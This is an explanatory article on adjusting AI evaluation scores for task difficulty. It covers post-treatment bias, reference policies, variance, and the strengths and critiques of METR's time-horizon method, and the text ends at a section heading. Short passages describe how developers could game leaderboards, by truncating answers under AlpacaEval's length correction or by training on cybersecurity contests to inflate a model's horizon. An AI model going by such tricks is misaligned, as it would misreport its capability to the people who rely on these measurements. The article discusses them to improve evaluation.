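# Measuring AI Task Difficulty Before the Evaluated System Acts

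## Why difficulty has to be measured before the system acts

Difficulty adjustment means accounting for how hard each task was when comparing the performance of AI systems. It matters most when the systems worked on different tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example in which one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's. The second model may have scored higher only because last year's questions were easier. The problem is worse in deployment, where two AI customer-service agents each get whatever tickets arrive, and nobody has written those tickets to be equally hard.

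To adjust for difficulty, an evaluator needs a label or number for how hard each task is. The evaluator can then compare systems separately on easy and hard tasks, or subtract from each result the typical score for a task of that difficulty. The arithmetic is routine, but finding a trustworthy label is harder because the evaluated system (the AI model or agent under test) has helped produce much of what an evaluator can observe about a task.

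The log of a run, which is one complete attempt at a task, records how many steps the system took, how long it worked and perhaps how frustrated the user was at the end. These all tend to rise with difficulty, but they are *affected features*, meaning properties of the run that the system's own actions help to determine. For example, a careless agent can take many steps on a task that needs only a few. A *difficulty anchor* is a measure of difficulty that the system's actions cannot change. The natural place to look for one is the *initial state*, which is everything about the task and its environment just before the system first acts.

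### Two agents and their tickets

Suppose two agents, A and B, each handle 200 support tickets, of which 100 start out easy and 100 start out hard. B solves 90 of the easy tickets and 40 of the hard ones, for a total of 130, or 65%. A has a grating manner and angers half of the customers with easy tickets. It solves 45 of the 50 easy tickets whose customers stay calm, 25 of the 50 whose customers it angers, and 40 of the hard tickets. Its total is 110, or 55%, which is ten points below B's.

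Now suppose the evaluator kept no record of how the tickets looked at the start, and grades them by the customer's mood at the end: calm means easy, angry means hard. (Assume that customers with hard tickets end up angry whichever agent they get, and that B angers none of the others.)

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All tickets | 110 of 200 (55%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Easy at the start | 70 of 100 (70%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
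| Hard at the start | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Customer calm at the end | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Customer angry at the end | 65 of 150 (43%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

When the tickets are grouped by final mood, A matches B on the "easy" ones and beats it on the "hard" ones. If the evaluator weights the two groups equally, A scores 66.7% and B scores 65%. A now leads by nearly two points instead of trailing by ten, although the underlying results are the same.

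The reversal comes from 50 tickets that started easy but became harder because of A, which then solved only half of them. Counted as easy, they lower A's success rate on easy tickets from 90% to 70%. Grading by final mood counts them as hard instead. There they raise A's rate, because 50% is better than the 40% that either agent achieves on tickets that were hard from the start, so A gets credit for coping with trouble it caused. More data would not help, since the percentages would be the same with two million tickets per agent. Grading by the initial state returns the 50 tickets to the easy group. A then trails by 20 points on easy tickets and ties on hard ones, which accurately describes the two agents.

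*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this set-up. It has 580 tasks in ten domains, including airlines and banking, in which a language model plays the user. Each task carries an emotion condition, such as frustration or anxiety. The simulator draws the user's reply at turn $t$ from a distribution $\pi_{\text{user}}(\cdot \mid u, e, h_t)$, where $u$ is the task instruction, $e$ the emotion condition and $h_t$ the conversation so far. Since $e$ stays the same throughout the episode, an evaluator could safely grade task difficulty by it. The mood the user shows in the conversation also depends on $h_t$, and therefore on the agent. A simulated user who is tired of needless questions can end the conversation as unsatisfied, and the agent then receives a reward of −1 if it has not finished the task. The benchmark sensibly counts that ending as part of the agent's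 performance, but treating it as a sign that the ticket was hard would repeat the mistake in the table.

Using run length to measure difficulty can lead to the same mistake. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, note that benchmarks for AI agents often estimate difficulty from quantities such as the number of steps or the elapsed time. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), a study of coding agents' logs, treats longer runs as a sign of more complex tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks, with only minor gaps in the data. When they compared each agent's runs across tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones, as earlier studies had reported. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer. This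 second comparison is confounded, since the agents that succeed may simply be better agents with more thorough habits. That confound is also the problem with using run length to measure difficulty, because run length depends on the agent's habits as well as the task.

### The same error in statistics

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. They call the thing whose effect they want to measure the treatment, and a variable that the treatment can change a post-treatment variable. In an AI evaluation, the treatment is the choice of system, so every feature the system can affect is a post-treatment variable. The classic source is Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment* (1984). *Causal Inference* (2017), a review of the field, credits Rosenbaum and a 1957 paper by William Cochran with showing that adjusting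 for such a variable as if it came before the treatment generally biases the estimate of the effect. A medical example, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) touches on, shows why. A drug that saves lives will save some weak patients who would otherwise have died, so the treated survivors are a weaker group than the untreated survivors. Comparing only survivors therefore makes the drug look worse than it is.

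Rosenbaum describes two circumstances in which adjusting for a post-treatment variable may be advisable. Both arise in observational studies, where the treatment is not randomised and bias can result from either adjusting or not adjusting. In the first, the variable is a plausible substitute for an earlier one that nobody recorded, as when a researcher has pupils' test scores from their second year of high school but none from before it. In the second, the groups still differ considerably on a post-treatment variable that the treatment should hardly have affected. In both cases he wants the researcher to try a range of assumptions about how much the treatment changed the variable. An evaluator who has only old support logs is in roughly the same position as the school researcher. The customer's final mood may be the only remaining evidence of how a ticket began, and using it may be better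 than nothing, provided the evaluator also checks what happens to the ranking if the agent caused a tenth of the anger, or half of it.

The later demonstration that did most to spell out the danger in experiments comes from political science. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, went through 75 articles with experiments from three leading journals and found that 35 of them conditioned on a post-treatment variable. Randomisation gives an experimenter two groups that are alike on average, and conditioning of this kind undoes it. In simplified notation, the difference an analyst computes among subjects with the same value $x$ of the post-treatment variable is

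$$\delta = \tau + \lambda\,\big(E[u \mid T=1, x] - E[u \mid T=0, x]\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect, $T$ marks who got the treatment, $u$ is some other cause of the outcome and $\lambda$ is the strength of its influence. The term in brackets is zero on average if $x$ was settled before the treatment. Otherwise it can take either sign and any size. With the tickets, $x$ is the final mood and $u$ is how hard the ticket was at the start: a third of A's angry customers came with an easy ticket, and none of B's did.

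Montgomery and colleagues then produced the bias on purpose. They had 1,234 people, recruited online, read a short biography of Allison Eid, a justice on the Colorado Supreme Court. A random group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible choice for the US Supreme Court. The participants, most of them Democrats, then rated their likelihood of voting to keep her in office on a four-point scale. The extra fact lowered support by 0.214 points. The researchers then added a control that a journal reviewer might well have asked for, the distance between participants' own politics and where they placed Eid on a seven-point scale, even though participants had placed her after reading the biography. With this control, the effect shrank to −0.057, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra fact seemed to raise support by 0.257 among participants who felt close to Eid and lower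 it by 0.460 among the rest.

The explanation resembles that of the ticket example. Hearing about the Trump endorsement made Eid look more conservative, 4.78 on the scale instead of 3.82. So the people who felt close to her after hearing about it were, on average, slightly right of centre, while those who felt close to her without hearing about it were slightly left of centre. The subgroup analysis compared these two groups and attributed the difference between them to the endorsement. Montgomery and colleagues advise researchers to measure control variables before the treatment. Testing whether the treatment changed a control variable is no substitute, they add, because failing to detect a change does not show that there was none.

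An analyst can also make this error through the choice of sample. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook that calls adjustment for post-treatment variables "almost always a bad idea", gives the example of estimating the effect of education on wages using data only on employed people. Education affects who has a job, so restricting the sample to employed people conditions on a post-treatment variable. An evaluator who discards tickets that customers abandoned risks the same error, because the agent may have driven those customers away.

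The one good reason to hold an affected feature constant is to ask a different question. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which a language model judges whether an evaluated model's answer beats a baseline model's, and the judge favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Its regression includes the difference in length, which is afterwards set to zero, and the difficulty of each instruction for the baseline, which Dubois and colleagues point out the evaluated model does not cause. Before the correction, asking the baseline model to be terse or wordy moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%; after it, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. But a developer could exploit the correction by cutting short the answers to instructions that a model handles badly, because the regression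 would then attribute the poor results to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty to limit how much the length term can explain. The difficulty term needs no such penalty for a model that joins the leaderboard later, because its value for each instruction is already fixed and the model's answers cannot change it.

### Where an anchor can come from

One way to measure difficulty beforehand is to time skilled humans on a task or ask experts to rate how hard it looks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, bases its "time horizon" on human completion times. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives each task an estimated completion time for a skilled user. Human completion times match AI performance only loosely. The five models in that study did badly (a mean partial score below 0.3) on 76.3% of the tasks that take a person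 more than two hours, but they also did badly on 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. Human time is still a fixed reference point, since no model can change it, but it measures difficulty only for humans.

An evaluator can also measure difficulty with a *reference policy*. A policy is a rule, program or model that chooses actions based on what it observes, and a reference policy is one that the evaluator keeps fixed throughout the evaluation, such as a crude script or last year's model. The evaluator runs it on each task from the initial state and uses the results to measure difficulty. A group of agents can also serve as the reference. *DARE* (2026), a paper on automated software repair, defines a task's difficulty as the share of agents that fail it. Different groups of agents ranked the tasks similarly, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92, but the difficulty values depend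 on which agents are in the group. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) object more strongly, arguing in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* that a difficulty estimate tied to one model captures that model's weaknesses and not the difficulty of the environment. This objection is less serious when comparing two systems. An unusual reference usually makes the measure less precise, but neither system can influence it. The evaluator must keep the evaluated system out of the reference group, because otherwise its own failures would count as evidence that the task was hard.

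The third source is a *snapshot*, a stored copy of an environment that the evaluator can restore, such as a disk image or a database saved at a given minute. If every system starts from the same snapshot, the starting difficulty is the same for all of them, and nobody has to measure it. Snapshots also make reference policies practical, because the evaluator can restore a state whenever the reference policy needs another try. Many environments cannot be restored this way. As Wang remarks, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so a human customer who has dealt with agent A cannot come to agent B in the same state.

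A difficulty measurement needs to be independent of the evaluated system, which is not quite the same as being taken early. Krsteski and Meyer correctly class human completion times with the signals that appear only after someone has attempted the task, but such a time is still a good anchor if the evaluated system had no influence on it. Measuring early can also cause problems. Matthew Blackwell and colleagues warn that asking people questions before an experiment can change how they respond to the treatment. A support desk would run that risk if it asked customers to rate their annoyance before connecting them, whereas an evaluator working on a copy of the environment would avoid it.

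### The reference value and the adjusted score

Write $s_0$ for the initial state and $R$ for the result of a run, say 1 for a solved ticket and 0 for an unsolved one. The *reference value* of a state is the average result that the reference policy gets from it:

$$V_{\text{ref}}(s_0) = E[R \mid s_0,\ \text{reference policy acts}].$$

The *adjusted score* of a run by the evaluated system is $R - V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)$. Averaged over many runs, it estimates how much better or worse the evaluated system does than the reference policy would have done on the same tasks. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related quantity to decide when a reviewer should step in to check an agent's work. The paper defines a policy's value as the expected outcome of following it throughout, and its gain as that value minus the value of a reference policy, in this case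 never stepping in. It too groups cases using only information recorded before the random assignment.

Suppose a reference policy solves 80% of the easy tickets and 30% of the hard ones. It would average 55% on the original 200 tickets, so A's adjusted score is 0 and B's is +10 points. Because both systems had the same mix of tickets, subtracting the reference average leaves the ten-point gap between them unchanged. The adjustment matters when the mixes differ. Suppose A instead gets 150 easy and 50 hard tickets, B gets the opposite, and each system's success rate at each initial difficulty level stays the same. A now solves 62.5% and B 52.5%, so the worse agent has the higher raw score. The reference would have averaged 67.5% on A's tickets and 42.5% on B's, so the adjusted scores are −5 for A and +10 for B, which puts B ahead again.

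However, A's score did fall from 0 to −5, because A does worse than the reference on easy tickets and better on hard ones, and the new mix gives it more easy ones. An adjusted score averages the gain across the tasks a system happened to receive, so it still depends partly on the mix when the gain varies with difficulty. Reporting the gain separately for easy and hard tasks, or reweighting both systems to a common mix, removes this dependence.

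It also matters that the reference value is computed from the starting state, $s_0$. Suppose the evaluator instead computes it from the conversation as the agent left it, and the reference solves 30% of the tickets with an angry customer, whoever caused the anger. On the original tickets, A's adjusted score becomes +12.5 and B's stays at +10. The adjustment again depends on customer anger, which the agent can affect.

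### How much noise an anchor removes

Even a fair comparison can be too noisy to settle anything. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a standard identity, the law of total variance, to evaluation scores. If $p$ is a system's success rate on a given task, the variance of its results splits into a part between tasks and a part within them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)].$$

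Results vary between tasks because some tasks are harder than others, and within a task because the same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on another. A difficulty anchor can remove only between-task variance.

If half the tasks in a set have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. Each task's rate lies 0.4 from the average, so the between-task part of the variance is 0.4² = 0.16, and the within-task part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A perfect anchor, which tracks the success rate exactly, removes the 0.16 and leaves a residual variance of 0.09. With that anchor, 72 tasks give as precise an average as 200 without it.

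Those numbers overstate how much the method helps, because the tasks fall into two extreme groups. Miller considers a case where success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total variance is again 0.25, but the between-task part is only 1/12 and the within-task part is 1/6, so even a perfect anchor would remove just a third of the total. Similarly, Wang finds across many benchmarks and pairs of models that, once both models answer the same questions, the noise from rerunning a model is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce the noise that remains at that stage, while a better measure of difficulty does not.

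A poor anchor can also add noise. If the reference values in the two-clump example were 0.9 and 0.1 but were unrelated to the evaluated system's success rates, subtracting them would raise the variance from 0.25 to 0.41. Statisticians avoid this with a technique called control variates, which scales the subtracted amount according to how well the two agree.

The evaluator has to estimate the reference value from a finite number of runs, which adds variance. Averaging $m$ runs divides their within-task variance by $m$, as Miller shows for repeated answers to a question. If the reference has the same success rates as the evaluated system, its estimated value has a variance of $0.09/m$. With $m = 4$ that is 0.0225, which raises the residual variance from 0.09 to 0.1125. With a single reference run, the residual variance is 0.18, and more than half of the benefit is lost. Rerunning the evaluated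 system does not reduce this error, because the error is in the reference value. The error does cancel when two systems attempt the same tasks and the evaluator subtracts the same estimates from both, but then the evaluator doesn't need a reference policy and can take the difference between the two systems on each task, as Miller recommends.

### Coverage

An anchor is useful only on tasks where it exists and separates harder tasks from easier ones. Its *coverage* is the share of relevant tasks that meet both conditions. For example, Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 19 agents on 500 bug-fixing tasks. All 19 agents failed 55 of the tasks, and all 19 solved another 29. If an evaluator used these agents as the reference group, the 55 unsolved tasks would all get a reference value of 0 and the 29 solved by every agent would all get a value of 1, so the evaluator couldn't rank the tasks within either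 set. The anchor would cover the remaining 416 tasks, or 83%.

All 500 tasks have human difficulty ratings, but these can miss what makes a task hard for agents. Twelve of the 55 unsolved tasks need a change of ten lines or fewer in a single file, and human annotators estimated that each would take less than an hour, four of them less than 15 minutes. These ratings would place the 12 among the easier tasks, although all 19 agents failed them. Mehtiyev and Assunção trace the failures to gaps in the agents' understanding of how the software fits together, which neither the size of the fix nor the annotators' estimates captured.

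The evaluator can keep the 84 extreme tasks. Subtracting 0 or 1 introduces no bias, and a new system that solves 20 of the 55 gets full credit for each. But the adjustment removes no noise within either set, and it cannot show whether those 20 were the easiest or the hardest of the 55.

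## Human completion time: METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known difficulty anchor based on human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR stresses on its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that this is not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, and their speed does not affect the calculation.

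### How METR builds the scale

METR starts with a suite of tasks, currently 228, that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score every answer. METR pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get.

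It then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for $n$ times is the $n$th root of their product. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and it suits the next step, which uses the logarithm of time.

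Each model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and either passes or fails. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the logistic curve that METR fits to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $p$ is the model's predicted success rate on it. For each model, METR fits $h$, the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar problems, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

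The curve is easier to use by hand when written as odds, $p/(1-p) = (h/t)^\beta$. A model with $h = 60$ minutes and $\beta = 1$ has odds of four to one on a 15-minute task, a success rate of 80%. It succeeds 50% of the time on a 60-minute task and 20% of the time on a 240-minute task. Its 50% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

Now suppose the baseliners had all taken twice as long. The same three tasks would count as 30, 120 and 480 minutes. The model's results would still be 80%, 50% and 20%, so the curve would cross 50% at 120 minutes, and the horizon would double although the model is no better. A successor released seven months later with a horizon of two hours on the original times would have a horizon of four hours on the longer times. On either set of times, the horizon doubles in seven months. The growth rate depends only on the ratio between horizons,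 so an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change it.

A proportional error that grows with task length changes the measured growth rate. Suppose METR records a task of true length $t$ as $t' = c\,t^{a}$. Substituting this into the curve gives a horizon of $h' = c\,h^{a}$. The constant $c$ still has no effect on the growth rate, but $a$ multiplies it. If the longest task in the suite is 10,000 times as long as the shortest, then with $a = 1.1$ the records would overstate the longest by a factor of 2.5 relative to the shortest. A true doubling time of 7 months would then be measured as 6.4 months.

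That large error causes only a small change, and METR relies on this. Its task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000, so it expects even an error that varies with task length to have little effect on the long-run doubling time. The argument is weaker over short periods. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that people have not timed most of the longer tasks, and that if METR is systematically wrong about their lengths, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

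### The same models on a new set of tasks

If human time captured everything that makes a task hard, a model's horizon would stay the same, apart from noise, when METR changed the tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, provided an unplanned test of this. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. For 26 of the revised tasks it changed the human time. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then measured 14 models again, including these:

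| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 76 minutes under METR's new tasks and software, although the model had not changed. METR attributes most of such shifts to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and only a small share to the new software. To check the software's effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, with no consistent direction across the five. GPT-5 was not among them, so it is not known exactly how much each factor contributed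 to its increase.

Most of the new figures lie within the old 95% confidence intervals. GPT-5's original interval, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes. But those intervals allow for the variation expected from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the original 170, some in revised form. Because the two sets overlap so much, the intervals make the shifts look smaller than they are.

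The estimated time horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models mostly rose, so the trend became steeper. From 2023 onwards, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR did not remeasure the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Since the curve already accounts for human time, the tasks must differ in a kind of difficulty that human time doesn't measure.

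Comparisons between models changed too. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Each of these ratios compares the models on the same tasks. Dividing Opus 4.5's old figure by GPT-5's new one gives 1.35, but that ratio compares results on different suites, even though both figures are in minutes of human work.

The larger suite made the estimates more precise. The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon narrowed from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 2 to 21 hours) to 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). METR achieved this mainly by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 task lengths come from timing people, and the other 26 are estimates.

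### Where the scale runs out

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to locate the model's 50% point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the interval's upper end. David Rein of METR wrote at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

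Because there are so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis can greatly change the estimated horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the 34 tasks whose descriptions are public, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

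METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this record is better than the real one. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so it can fit a few failures there only by flattening overall, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

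In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

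Adding very long tasks raises the ceiling, but the lengths at the top of the scale then rely even more on estimates. For open-ended tasks, someone has to judge the result as well as the length. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### The choices behind a human time

A task's human completion time depends on whom the evaluator timed and under what rules. METR acknowledges that other reasonable conventions could change its horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

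One such convention is to ignore failed attempts. Suppose three people try a task. Two finish it, after two hours and three hours, and the third gives up after six. METR would record the geometric mean of the two successes, about 2.4 hours. Counting the third person as needing more than six hours would raise the mean to at least 3.3 hours. METR leaves failures out because its baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but it agrees that including them would make the measured times longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with failed attempts included and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

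The people who finished are probably faster than the rest, so keeping only their times makes the scale understate how long tasks take people. This selection happened among the baseliners, unlike the selection in the wage example, and it affects every evaluated system alike.

A model's time horizon also depends on the baseliners' skill. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. If METR had timed those engineers instead, the task times would be shorter and every model's horizon would fall.

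Familiarity with the work has a similar effect. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained so that people and models both start without prior context, whereas most professionals work on projects they already know. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. Similarly, if a support desk timed newcomers on its tickets, the tickets that depend most on inside knowledge would look harder than its regular staff find them.

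If nobody tried a task or nobody finished it, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. A task that nobody finished is likely to be one of the hardest, so METR has the least direct evidence about the tasks that matter most for measuring the strongest models.

METR measured the error in the timings using tasks that several people had completed, and the error in the estimates using tasks that had been estimated before someone completed them. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A single timing of eight hours is therefore compatible with a true length anywhere from under three hours to 24 hours. The geometric mean of four timings would usually be within a factor of about 1.7.

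This noise makes the longest recorded times more likely to be too high than too low. A task can end up among the longest because it really is long or because its recorded time is too high. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, much as expected from the algebra above. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, whose quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for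 this bias because METR has not released the necessary data.

More timings would settle several of these questions, but having three people complete each of the 31 longest tasks would take at least 744 hours of skilled work, and more once some attempts fail. METR describes both writing tasks and timing people on them as very expensive, and says it did the least work that would support a sufficiently robust result. That was defensible for the original purpose of measuring a growth trend across several orders of magnitude, but it is harder to defend now that people cite the horizons of individual models.

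### Critics and replies

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. One of Witkin's complaints is that the results depend on a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. In a general reply to critics that does not name Witkin, METR concedes that few people timed each task and that top engineers would be faster. METR answers that adding random noise to the human times barely changed the results, and that applying the same conventions throughout mattered most.

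This is a good answer for the trend, because a sample that is uniformly too slow or too fast doesn't change the growth rate. Comparisons between models on the same suite also remain valid. But a horizon still can't be taken literally as the time a representative professional would need. If the baseliners took twice as long as representative professionals, a model with a five-hour horizon can do tasks that take a representative professional two and a half hours. If they took half as long, the figure is ten hours.

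Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are contrived. A program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource and few penalize mistakes. METR's original paper lists these differences from real work and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's explanation is that developers can train models on anything a program can grade. To write gradable tasks that did not overstate performance in real work, it would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do. This explanation does not make the tasks more representative of real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart greatly exceed what OpenAI and Google see in their internal work.

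*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* raises the opposite objection, that METR's horizons may be too low. METR defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. That threshold is the same for every task length and is not based on how often people succeed, though people also fail at long, hard tasks. Suppose that experts complete only 30% of the 100-hour tasks in some suite. A model that also completes 30% is as good as the experts, but METR's method would report a horizon of less than 100 hours, which makes the model look worse than them.

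The obvious remedy is to compare each model with the human success rate on tasks of the same length. METR ignores failed attempts because baseliners may often have failed for reasons unrelated to the task, though it did not offer this as a reply to this argument. If baseliners did often fail this way, their raw success rate understates what people can do, and models would match it too easily. A fair rate would require paying people to persist with tasks that take days, which METR has mostly been unable to do even once per task. The choice of threshold matters much less when comparing two models, because the same threshold applies to both.

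### Does human time track what is hard for AI?

Across METR's suite, models succeed less often as human completion time rises, which is why a single curve can summarise their results. But among tasks of similar length, human time leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. GPT-5's horizon on the results page is about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed around a third every time, failed around a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

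The variance formula from the previous section shows how much a better anchor could add. Suppose that GPT-5's success rate on each of the mixed tasks is 0.5. Its average over the whole band is also 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Only the mixed tasks vary from run to run, so the within-task part is a third of the total, or about 0.083. The other two-thirds, about 0.167, is variance between tasks with nearly equal human times. That share would be larger if the success rates on the mixed tasks were higher or lower than 0.5. An evaluator who gave one agent the third that GPT-5 always passes and another agent the third that it always fails would wrongly conclude from the matching human times that the two agents had equally hard work.

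Differences between kinds of work are larger. METR applied its method to other fields and found horizons for mathematics fairly similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Much of this gap comes from models' difficulty perceiving the screen, a step that takes a sighted person no time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on the company's research tasks falls as estimated human hours rise, but also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR mentions that the link between human time and success seems to vanish on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should reflect an engineer's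 hours reasonably well, and the METR researcher who reports the finding could not explain it.

Because of these differences, a developer could raise a model's horizon without improving the model generally. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of zero on tasks of two to four hours, and suggests that this was probably because that range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. The model would be better at cybersecurity, but the curve would show improvement on all tasks of that length.

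METR's choice of tasks can also favour or disfavour models. It mostly writes tasks that current models cannot do but that models may manage within a year or two, and it acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. Among tasks that take people an hour, METR is more likely to include those that current models fail than those that are already easy for AI. The failures of earlier systems therefore help determine which tasks are given a human completion time.

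*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* accounts for differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns each task a difficulty and each model an ability. It concludes that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. If a model passes a typical two-hour task 80% of the time, its average success rate across all two-hour tasks will be lower, because unusually hard tasks lower the average more than unusually easy ones raise it.

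METR's own checks suggest that its 80% horizons may instead be too low, since those of recent models rose by up to 100% when METR tried other plausible curves. A tenfold overstatement also seems unlikely because METR fits each model's curve to all of its results, so unusually hard tasks have already made the curve flatter. Still, because the two analyses disagree even about the direction of the error, the 80% figures are a poor basis for choosing between models with similar horizons. The 50% figures are more stable, at least for models well below the ceiling.

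Researchers have begun to look for sources of difficulty that human completion time misses. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to explore the environment of each of METR's longer tasks and score the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors that might make it hard for an AI. One possible source of difficulty is how precisely a task specifies what counts as correct. METR has speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode, another coding benchmark, than on Time Horizon 1.1 because MirrorCode's tasks have exact, checkable specifications, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. An evaluator can label a specification's precision before any system starts the task, and could use that label alongside human time. Familiarity from training is harder to label because it depends on each model's training history and so varies between systems.

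## Rating a task from its description: people and trained predictors

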